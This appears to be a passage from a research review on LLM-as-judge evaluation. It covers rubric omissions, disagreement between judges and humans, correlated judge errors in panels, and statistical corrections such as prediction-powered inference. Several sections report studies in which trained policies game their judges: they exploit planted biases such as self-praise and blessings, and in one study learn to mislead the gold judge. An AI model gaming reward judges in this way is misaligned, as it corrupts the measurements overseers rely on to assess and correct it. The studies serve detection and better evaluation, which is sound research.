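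### What the rubric leaves out

Accurate marking doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with those of the untrained base model on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't.

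The two methods chose the same answer on only 28% of the 432 prompts where both produced a clear majority winner. The models' ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy got worse.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
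| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement an answer might make.

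Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding problems fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

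The size of the reversal depends on the instructions that replaced the rubric. These told the judges to rate conciseness and relevance as well as completeness, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These are sensible standards for medical advice, but they emphasize the trained policy's weaknesses. Without them, the judges might have preferred the base model less often.

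The result on HealthBench was similar but weaker. Its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding problems. Among 718 prompts with clear winners, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68%, and judges without it preferred the base model on 57%. The smaller reversal fits the explanation because these rubrics are more balanced, but the prompts also differed. A direct test would train policies on the same prompts with different rubric weights, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for later work. They also had only one training run for each setting.

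The self-internalization gap did not reveal this problem. In the run with the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end because it measures progress toward answers written for the same rubric. If those answers are too long and contain too many unchecked claims, a shrinking gap means the policy is learning to write that way.

Incomplete rubrics do less damage than wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* covers an experiment in which reversing the criteria cut the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered it gradually. The review compares the reversed criteria to a judge that does worse than chance, and the incomplete ones to a judge that is only less accurate. It also mentions that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when their training rubrics were written without reference answers, and 35.9 when they were written with them.

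### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't be sure which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both visible by adding a known bias themselves. They didn't repeat the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, but they reproduced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions. The reward was

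$$\text{proxy score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

Qwen3.5-27B produced the clean score by marking answers against a rubric. A second copy of the model gave a bonus of 1 if the answer had the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They considered exploitation to have begun once the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

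The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer had it.

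| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began later when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes a feature more frequent if it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. A short test run could therefore miss a bias such as self-praise, which took more than 450 steps to appear. The relationship is tentative because it rests on only six cases.

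Tests after training show that the damage may not show up in a win-rate. The next table compares the VerInstruct policies' win-rates on Arena-Hard with their scores on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training reward | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
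| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy that learned to praise itself had the highest win-rate on Arena-Hard and the lowest score on IFBench, which tests instruction following. Its 2-point lead in win-rate over the policy trained with the clean reward could easily be chance, but the win-rate did not reflect a loss of nearly 10 points on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favors self-praise.

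The study's bonus was large and all-or-nothing, whereas real biases are usually smaller and mixed together. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 didn't change the order in which the policies discovered the features. The clean score is also only a model's estimate, and the study trained a single small policy.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for signs of exploitation. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and in five, its best version placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps of the reference. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in half of the runs.

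### When the two measures stayed together

Training against a judge doesn't always produce this divergence. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rewards from gpt-oss-120b and the panel rose together until the end of training, and the HealthBench score also held up. The judge's errors did not become more common later in training. The policy did improve as measured by the rubric, and the remaining problem was the rubric itself.

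Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead this same model when it was the gold judge, so its good record with rubrics doesn't guarantee that it's reliable. A judge may be harder to manipulate when it marks many specific criteria than when it gives one overall score. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a small KL penalty and stopped after about 475 steps, while in Liu and colleagues' study, which used no penalty, the misleading strategy took 700 to 1,000 steps to emerge. Batch sizes and policies also differed, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

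Human judgments are the best evidence of a real improvement. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy trained with rewards tailored to each prompt. Human annotators compared it with its starting version without knowing which was which. The table shows the majority verdicts of the annotators and of four LLM judges. The last column counts ties as half a win.

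| Judges | Trained policy wins | Ties | Trained policy loses | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 71% |
| LLM majority | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 75% |

The LLM judges declared fewer ties than the annotators, but the two win-rates differ by only 4 points. The annotators weren't experts and the sample was small, so the paper treats the result as a check on the direction of the change. Still, this was the only experiment here that asked people which answer they preferred, and they preferred the trained policy. Non-experts could have overlooked some of the factual errors that lowered the medical policy's ratings, so their preference is weaker evidence on questions where accuracy matters most.

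## How a change of judge changes the conclusion

In that last experiment, people and LLM judges compared the same answers and picked the same winner. But judges sometimes disagree, so grading the same answers with a different judge can change how the models rank. Changing the baseline or the grading format can also change the ranking.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim tested how changing the judge affects the conclusion, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that covered 33 pairings of nine models from 2025. Each comparison came with a vote from the user who wrote the prompt. Five LLM judges each decided every comparison with the two responses in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the judges' verdicts.

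They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and another to each judge's verdicts, then compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. Nine models form 36 pairs, so the last column of the table can be calculated from tau.

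| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim's first hypothesis was that judges would often disagree with voters on single comparisons (a median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the models much as voters did (a median tau above 0.8). The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, still below the threshold.

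Ties explain part of the low kappa. The judges called ties on 12% to 22% of comparisons, and each tie counted as a disagreement because the study included only votes that picked a winner. If judges and voters chose each slot equally often, Haiku's kappa implies that it agreed with the voter on about 69% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. For Luna the figure is about 54%, hardly better than chance.

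Much of the change in the rankings comes from how the judges scored particular developers' models. Voters ranked the three Anthropic models last. Luna gave Anthropic's models a win-rate about 25 points higher than voters did, which moved them up. The Opus and Sonnet judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

Haiku and Flash-Lite also disagreed with the voters, but this hardly changed the ranking. They rated Anthropic's models 10 to 11 points lower than voters did, and Google's and OpenAI's models 10 to 16 points higher. Google's and OpenAI's models already held the top four places, so these judges mostly widened existing gaps. The judges may have had a bias that happens to match the human ranking, or they may have been less erratic than individual voters, whose random choices pull win-rates toward 50%.

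The two larger Anthropic judges, Opus and Sonnet, agreed less with voters than the smaller Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. Lower agreement with voters doesn't make Opus a worse judge of correctness. The judges' reasoning settings also differed, with Luna's switched off and Opus's and Sonnet's set to low.

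Nine models are too few for tau to separate biased judges from noisy ones. Every judge's tau was within the range that random errors at the same rate would produce. The differences between developers are better evidence of bias because each is based on at least 870 comparisons.

### What a second judge adds

Evaluators without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the three cheapest judges. For the 23 pairings in which the votes showed a statistically significant winner, they counted how often a judge also found a significant winner and how often that winner matched the votes.

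| Source of the conclusion | Pairings with a conclusion | Conclusions that match the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the voters' conclusions, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. The 95% interval for the improvement was 5 to 19 percentage points. This supported the second hypothesis, that agreement between judges from different companies makes a conclusion more reliable.

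Requiring a second judge to agree helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes, removing six of its seven wrong conclusions. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't help, because each had only one wrong conclusion and it was the same one. For someone already using Haiku, requiring Luna to agree did harm, because it discarded 15 correct conclusions, kept the wrong one and left a result for only 35% of the pairings. Without human votes, an evaluator couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

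The result therefore depends heavily on which judges were in the study. Han and Kim had registered a fourth cheap judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results from the Anthropic judges. They say they dropped it because they opened no additional hosting account. Including it could have made the average gain larger or smaller.

The third hypothesis was that judges would need at most twice as many comparisons as human voters to identify the winner reliably. For each of the 23 pairings where voters gave one model a win-rate of at least 60%, Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and looked for the smallest size at which 95% of samples gave the voters' winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts in 22 of these pairings, while human voters needed 50 or more votes in eight. The hypothesis held for every judge except Luna.

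However, the typical figures leave out many failures. In six pairings, Sonnet didn't reliably identify the voters' winner at any sample size. The same was true of Opus in eight pairings and Luna in 16. More verdicts can't help when a judge's bias has pushed a win-rate to the wrong side of 50%.

The last hypothesis was that judges would disagree with the voter on the same comparisons more often than they would by chance. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, all three would have disagreed with the voter in 3.5%.

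This finding is statistically clear but hard to interpret. When each comparison has only one vote, as in the Arena team's analysis of unanimous judges, the finding could reflect either a shared bias or erratic voters. Han and Kim suspect that erratic votes explain much of their result, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion once votes were averaged over whole pairings.

### Code, personas and training data

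Software developers also disagree with LLM judges, and which judge agrees with them most depends on the task. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on developers' choices between two pieces of code. The developers made these choices during automatic code completion, requested edits to existing code, and chat about programming. The table gives the most accurate judge for each task, first on the pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two pieces, then on all pairs.

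| Task | Best judge on consistent verdicts | Best judge on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4, 68.1% | GRM-Gemma-2B, 60.8% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic, 56.1% | PairRM, 47.0% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1, 67.4% | GPT-5 mini, 57.6% |

Six different judges come first in the six cells. Some of that variation is chance, since each task had only about 500 pairs and many judges had similar scores. The figures for consistent verdicts also cover a different set of pairs for each judge. Atla Selene 1 did best on chat by this measure, but its two accuracy figures (67.4% and 24.4%) suggest that it gave a consistent verdict on only about 36% of the pairs.

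In chat, the judges also preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. In completion, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. A coding model that explains everything at length could therefore win with an LLM judge and lose with developers. But Mittal and colleagues measured agreement on single choices, so their accuracy figures don't show that the leading coding model changes with the judge.

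The order of methods did change in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train a policy for people with different preferences. Three policies learned from true preference labels for only 20% of the training comparisons and a model's labels for the rest. That 20% was chosen at random, by the model's uncertainty (entropy), or by the paper's own method, WAPA, which estimates how much each label would help the person whose preference it records. A fourth policy learned from true labels alone.

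Thirteen people and three LLM judges ranked the four policies' answers to requests from people with written profiles. The results below convert each average rank r into a win-rate of (4 − r)/3 against the other three answers.

| Evaluator | Cases | Random | Entropy | WAPA | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 42% | 45% | 57% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96 | 53% | 48% | 51% | 48% |
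| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 55% | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen-Plus | 32 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 56% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32 | 52% | 50% | 44% | 54% |

On the same 96 cases, people ranked random selection last and DeepSeek ranked it first. People ranked WAPA first and GLM ranked it last, although GLM judged only a third of the cases. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the new method was no better than random selection.

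The sample is too small to show that DeepSeek prefers random selection. With 96 cases, random rankings would give each win-rate a standard error of up to 4 points, and DeepSeek's four win-rates are all within 3 points of 50%. It also chose a different best answer in 42 of the 96 cases when the researchers reversed the order. DeepSeek probably missed a difference that people noticed, and its ranking was mostly noise. The human results are uncertain too, because on the 20 cases that several people ranked, two people agreed on which of two answers was better only 48% of the time. Ding and colleagues treat the whole comparison as exploratory.

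The choice of judge can also matter before evaluation, when a reward model selects the training pairs. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs with a large score gap under one strong reward model could be almost tied under another with similar benchmark accuracy. The study used GPT-4 as the judge for all its win-rates, so it doesn't show whether the best way to select data changes with the evaluation judge.

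The best way to select pairs depended on the task. Deng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 2,000 pairs with large score gaps. The scores came either from a reward model or from a policy trained with DPO. For summaries, selecting with the reward model gave a win-rate of 66%, and selecting with the policy gave 31%. For dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the policy did better, with 92% against the reward model's 82%. GPT-4 was the judge in both cases, so a change of judge can't explain the reversal.

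### When the baseline decides the winner

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even if the judge stays the same. This can happen when preferences are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Suppose a judge ranks three models' answers to three prompts as follows.

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

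A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3, so each win-rate is 67%. Suppose a researcher uses one of the three models as the baseline and compares the other two with it.

| Baseline | Win-rates | Apparent winner | Winner in a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 33%, C 67% | C | B |
| B | C 33%, A 67% | A | C |
| C | A 33%, B 67% | B | A |

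Each baseline gives a different winner, and that winner is always the model that would lose the direct comparison. The judge ranks the answers to each prompt consistently, and the cycle appears only in the averages across prompts. A reward model can therefore produce a cycle too, even though its scores always put the answers to one prompt in a consistent order.

An LLM judge that compares two answers at a time can also produce a cycle on a single prompt, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. This might happen if an error decides the comparison of A with B, but a difference in tone decides the comparison of A with C. *ELSPR* (2025) describes marked non-transitivity in GPT-4's judgments and mentions that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

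Comparing every model with every other avoids depending on a single baseline, but it doesn't settle which model should rank first when the preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the example gives A, B and C the same strength. This is fair, but it predicts a 50% win-rate for every pairing, when one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time.

The choice of baseline matters less when preferences have no cycles. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, every baseline gives the same ranking, but the gaps change. Take two policies with strengths of 1 and 0.5. Against a baseline of strength 0, they win 73% and 62% of comparisons, a gap of 11 points. Against a baseline of strength 3, they win 12% and 8%, a gap of about 4 points. A researcher who chooses a baseline far above or below the policies can therefore miss a real difference between them.

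### When the grading format decides the winner

The grading format can also change the conclusion. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that constant error rates guarantee that the ranking is preserved on a pass/fail scale, but not on a scale with three or more grades.

Suppose that poor answers deserve 0 points, acceptable answers 1 and good answers 2. A lenient judge gives acceptable answers 2 points and grades all others correctly.

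| | Poor | Acceptable | Good | True average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Model Y | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The judge applies the same standard to both models and never grades a worse answer above a better one. It still ranks X above Y, although Y has the higher true average, because only X writes the kind of answer that the judge overrates. A win-rate could have the same problem if the judge handles ties badly, since win, tie and loss are also three grades.

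Changing the grading format sometimes changes what the judge measures. The panel in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues preferred the trained policy when it graded with a rubric and the base model when it graded without one. Forced choices can also hide that a rater found both answers acceptable. A report on a win-rate therefore has to give the baseline and grading format as well as the judge's name.

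### Why a panel may add little

If different judges make different mistakes, a panel that takes a majority vote should do better than any one of them. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, describes the ideal case, in which the judges' errors are independent. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 78% of the time and a vote of nine is right 90%. But if all nine judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

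*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges are from the ideal. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests used natural language inference, which asks, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the better one is known.

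On MNLI, the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula from the earlier discussion of noise, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. The other datasets gave similar results.

| Dataset | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
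| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote never clearly beat the best judge. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on that dataset.

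Choosing judges from different families did little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, two judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all came from different families. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, fewer than the full panel was. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

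More elaborate voting rules didn't solve the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the ideal. A rule based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Panels can still be useful when an evaluator lacks the labeled data to know which judge is best, because they protect against choosing the worst. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, below Haiku's 0.89 but far above Luna's 0.17. Kohli points out that earlier research favoring panels compared them with the average judge. A panel can beat the average judge without beating the best one. Three of Kohli's four tests involve classification instead of preferences, but RewardBench, the closest to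 a win-rate, had the fewest effective judges.

The errors that matter most for win-rates are those that favor one policy. If a panel of judges reports the average of its members' win-rates, its error is the average of theirs. If three judges are off by +9, +6 and −3 points, the panel is off by +4, which is worse than the most accurate of the three. The errors cancel completely only if those favoring one policy add up to the same total as those favoring the other.

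*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of judges that lean the same way. People compared chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Eight leading models then judged the same pairs, choosing one version or a tie. The models often disagreed with one another, with an average kappa of about 0.4, but their shared lean kept their errors from cancelling out.

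Seven of the eight judges preferred the advertisement after the answer, whether or not a label marked it as sponsored. The eighth, Mistral Large 3, preferred that position only for labeled advertisements. People also preferred labeled advertisements after the answer, but they preferred unlabeled ones late in the answer itself. A company that relied on these judges would probably put unlabeled advertisements after the answer, where people like them less, however many comparisons it ran.

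The human preference was modest but consistent. For unlabeled advertisements, the fitted scores imply that people would choose the late position over the end about 56% of the time, excluding ties. When Ai and colleagues split the data in half at random, the two halves gave nearly the same scores for the four positions.

After training on human choices, the small model Qwen3-8B predicted them better than any of the eight judges, though it had been less accurate than all of them before training. It matched 50.5% of people's three-way choices for labeled advertisements and 55.8% for unlabeled ones, while the best single judge reached 48.1% and 50.3%. It was also significantly more accurate than a majority vote of the eight judges. The comparison favors Qwen3-8B because it was trained on this exact task, but it shows that the human choices contained a pattern that the judges' predictions did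 not capture.

### When rankings stay the same

Other research is more encouraging about system-level agreement. JuStRank (2025) compared the model rankings produced by 48 judge set-ups with a leaderboard based on human preferences. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) tested combinations of prompts, judges, comparison formats and ways of aggregating verdicts. According to Han and Kim, both found that how well a judge gives individual verdicts can differ from how well it ranks models. Researchers often take this to mean that rankings are reliable even when individual verdicts are not, but this idea failed Han and Kim's test.

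Rankings can survive poor verdicts because random errors average out over many prompts, and because errors tend to occur where they affect the ranking least. Han and Kim mention a 2026 study of text ranking by Brocai and Becker in which judges disagreed mostly on pairs of similar quality. Errors on those pairs hardly affect the position of models that are far apart.

The two sets of results are compatible if changing the judge preserves a ranking only when the gaps between models are large compared with the judge's biases. Judging errors also shrink the measured gaps. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 4, and a bias of 5 points in favor of the weaker model reverses the order. A true lead of 30 points is measured as 12, so the same bias doesn't change the order.

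This may explain why AlpacaEval's ranking matches Chatbot Arena's closely when the models vary widely in strength but, as Xu and colleagues found, only weakly when they are close in strength. Han and Kim's nine models were all strong systems from the same year. Han and Kim also compared each judge with votes on the same answers it had judged, whereas a leaderboard uses different prompts and answers.

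Studies of alignment methods usually compare versions of one model that are only a few points apart, so evidence from broad leaderboards barely applies to them. Judging these versions may be easier in one respect, because they come from the same developer and may write in a similar style. A judge's bias for or against that developer would then affect both versions equally and cancel out. This advantage is smaller when one version has learned a new style during training, and it may disappear if the same judge also supplied the training labels.

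## Correcting and checking a proxy win-rate

When researchers compare versions of one model, the judge's biases may not cancel out. Researchers can measure these biases by collecting human votes on some of the comparisons the judge has already decided, then use the disagreements to correct the judge's win-rate on the rest.

### Inverting the error formula

The proxy win-rate w depends on the target win-rate t and on the judge's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, the shares of true wins and true losses that it calls correctly. Solving that formula for t gives

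$$t = \frac{w + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. In the earlier example, method B has a target win-rate of 48% and a proxy win-rate of 61.4%. With method B's own values of q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.65, the formula gives 0.264/0.55 = 0.48, which matches the target win-rate.

Correcting B's win-rate with method A's error rates (0.80 and 0.80) gives 0.414/0.60 = 0.69. This is 21 points too high, compared with 13 for the raw figure, because dividing by 0.60 magnifies the error caused by the mismatch between the two methods' error rates. Method A's own win-rate is correctly estimated at 55%, so B's false lead over A grows from 8 points to 14.

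*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the mismatch can be large with real judges. Two judges marked the answers Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table gives Youden's J (q₁ + q₀ − 1) for each judge, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
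|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, applying one model's error rates to both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. The paper recommends estimating J separately for each model and putting a confidence interval on the difference. If the interval excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, the models can't share error rates. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can, since a small labeled sample can easily miss a real difference. These tests compared the judges' verdicts with correctness rather than human preference.

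Training can change the error rates even more. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the judge was right on 67% of ordinary pairs and reported a win-rate of 94%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from ordinary pairs gives 182%, although the target win-rate is 74%. The impossible value is a useful warning, but software that caps results at 100% would hide it.

The human labels therefore have to cover the comparisons in the final evaluation, with answers from the finished policy. Labels collected before training, or on another method's answers, measure different errors. Landesberg and Narayan use a small labeled sample from each policy to test whether an existing calibration still holds. The test flagged the deliberately unhelpful policy that their conversion had overrated.

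### What the division costs

Error rates estimated from a labeled sample are uncertain. Suppose researchers have human votes on 500 of method B's comparisons and only the judge's verdicts on another 5,000.

| | Judge picks B | Judge picks baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pick B | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Humans pick baseline | 92 | 158 | 250 |
| Total | 317 | 183 | 500 |

By chance, this sample is slightly favorable to B, which wins 50% of the human votes instead of 48%. The estimated error rates are q₁ = 225/250 = 0.90 and q₀ = 158/250 = 0.632. If the judge's win-rate for B on the other 5,000 comparisons is 61.4%, the inverted formula gives 0.246/0.532, or 46.2%. Its standard error is approximately

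$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{t^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled losses and wins. The square root is 0.020, and dividing by 0.532 raises it to 0.037. The 95% interval then runs from 39% to 54%. With a J of 0.2, the division would multiply the uncertainty by five. More judge verdicts hardly help, because they reduce only the first term under the root, which is already small.

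The 500 human votes alone would give 50% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so here the corrected estimate is less precise than the votes alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the inverted formula does better than the votes. For a policy with a 50% win-rate and a judge equally accurate on wins and losses, the judge has to be right more than 85.4% of the time, even with unlimited judged comparisons. Win-rates further from 50% require higher accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

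Choosing which comparisons to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot sample, then label more wins or more losses, depending on which contributes more to the uncertainty. This works best when researchers can guess the human verdict in advance, for example from old data.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division. It estimates the judge's average error directly and subtracts it:

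$$\hat t = \underbrace{\text{judge's win-rate on unlabeled comparisons}}_{61.4\%} + \underbrace{\text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on labeled ones}}_{-13.4\%} = 48.0\%$$

Each verdict counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the example, the 25 missed wins each give a difference of +1, the 92 false wins each give −1, and the other 383 comparisons give 0. The average is (25 − 92)/500 = −0.134. The method also works with ties counted as 0.5, but this form of the inverted formula allows only wins and losses.

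The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two averages. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.614 × 0.386 = 0.237, and the differences have a variance of 117/500 − 0.134² = 0.216. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.237}{5000} + \frac{0.216}{500}} = 0.022$$

which gives a 95% interval from 44% to 52%. If the labeled comparisons are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased no matter why the judge errs.

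Rearranged, the formula gives the estimate as the human win-rate in the labeled sample (50%) plus the change in the judge's win-rate from the labeled sample to the rest (61.4% − 63.4% = −2 points). This drop indicates that the labeled comparisons were slightly more favorable to B than the rest. But if the judge makes many mistakes, the drop is poor evidence of that, and applying the full 2 points adds noise.

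An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. Here λ is 0.52, so the estimate is 50% − 0.52 × 2 points, or 49.0%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be nearly the human win-rate.

PPI++ has a simple interpretation when there are no ties. People preferred B in 225 of the 317 comparisons that the judge scored as wins for B (71%), and in 25 of the 183 that it scored as losses (14%). Counting each judge win as 0.71 and each judge loss as 0.14, then averaging over all 5,500 comparisons, gives 49.0%, the same as PPI++.

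| Estimate of B's win-rate | Value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 61.4% | 0.7 points | 60–63% |
| Human votes only | 50.0% | 2.2 points | 46–54% |
| Inverted formula | 46.2% | 3.7 points | 39–54% |
| PPI | 48.0% | 2.2 points | 44–52% |
| PPI++ | 49.0% | 1.9 points | 45–53% |

The uncorrected estimate has by far the shortest interval and is the only one whose interval misses the target of 48%.

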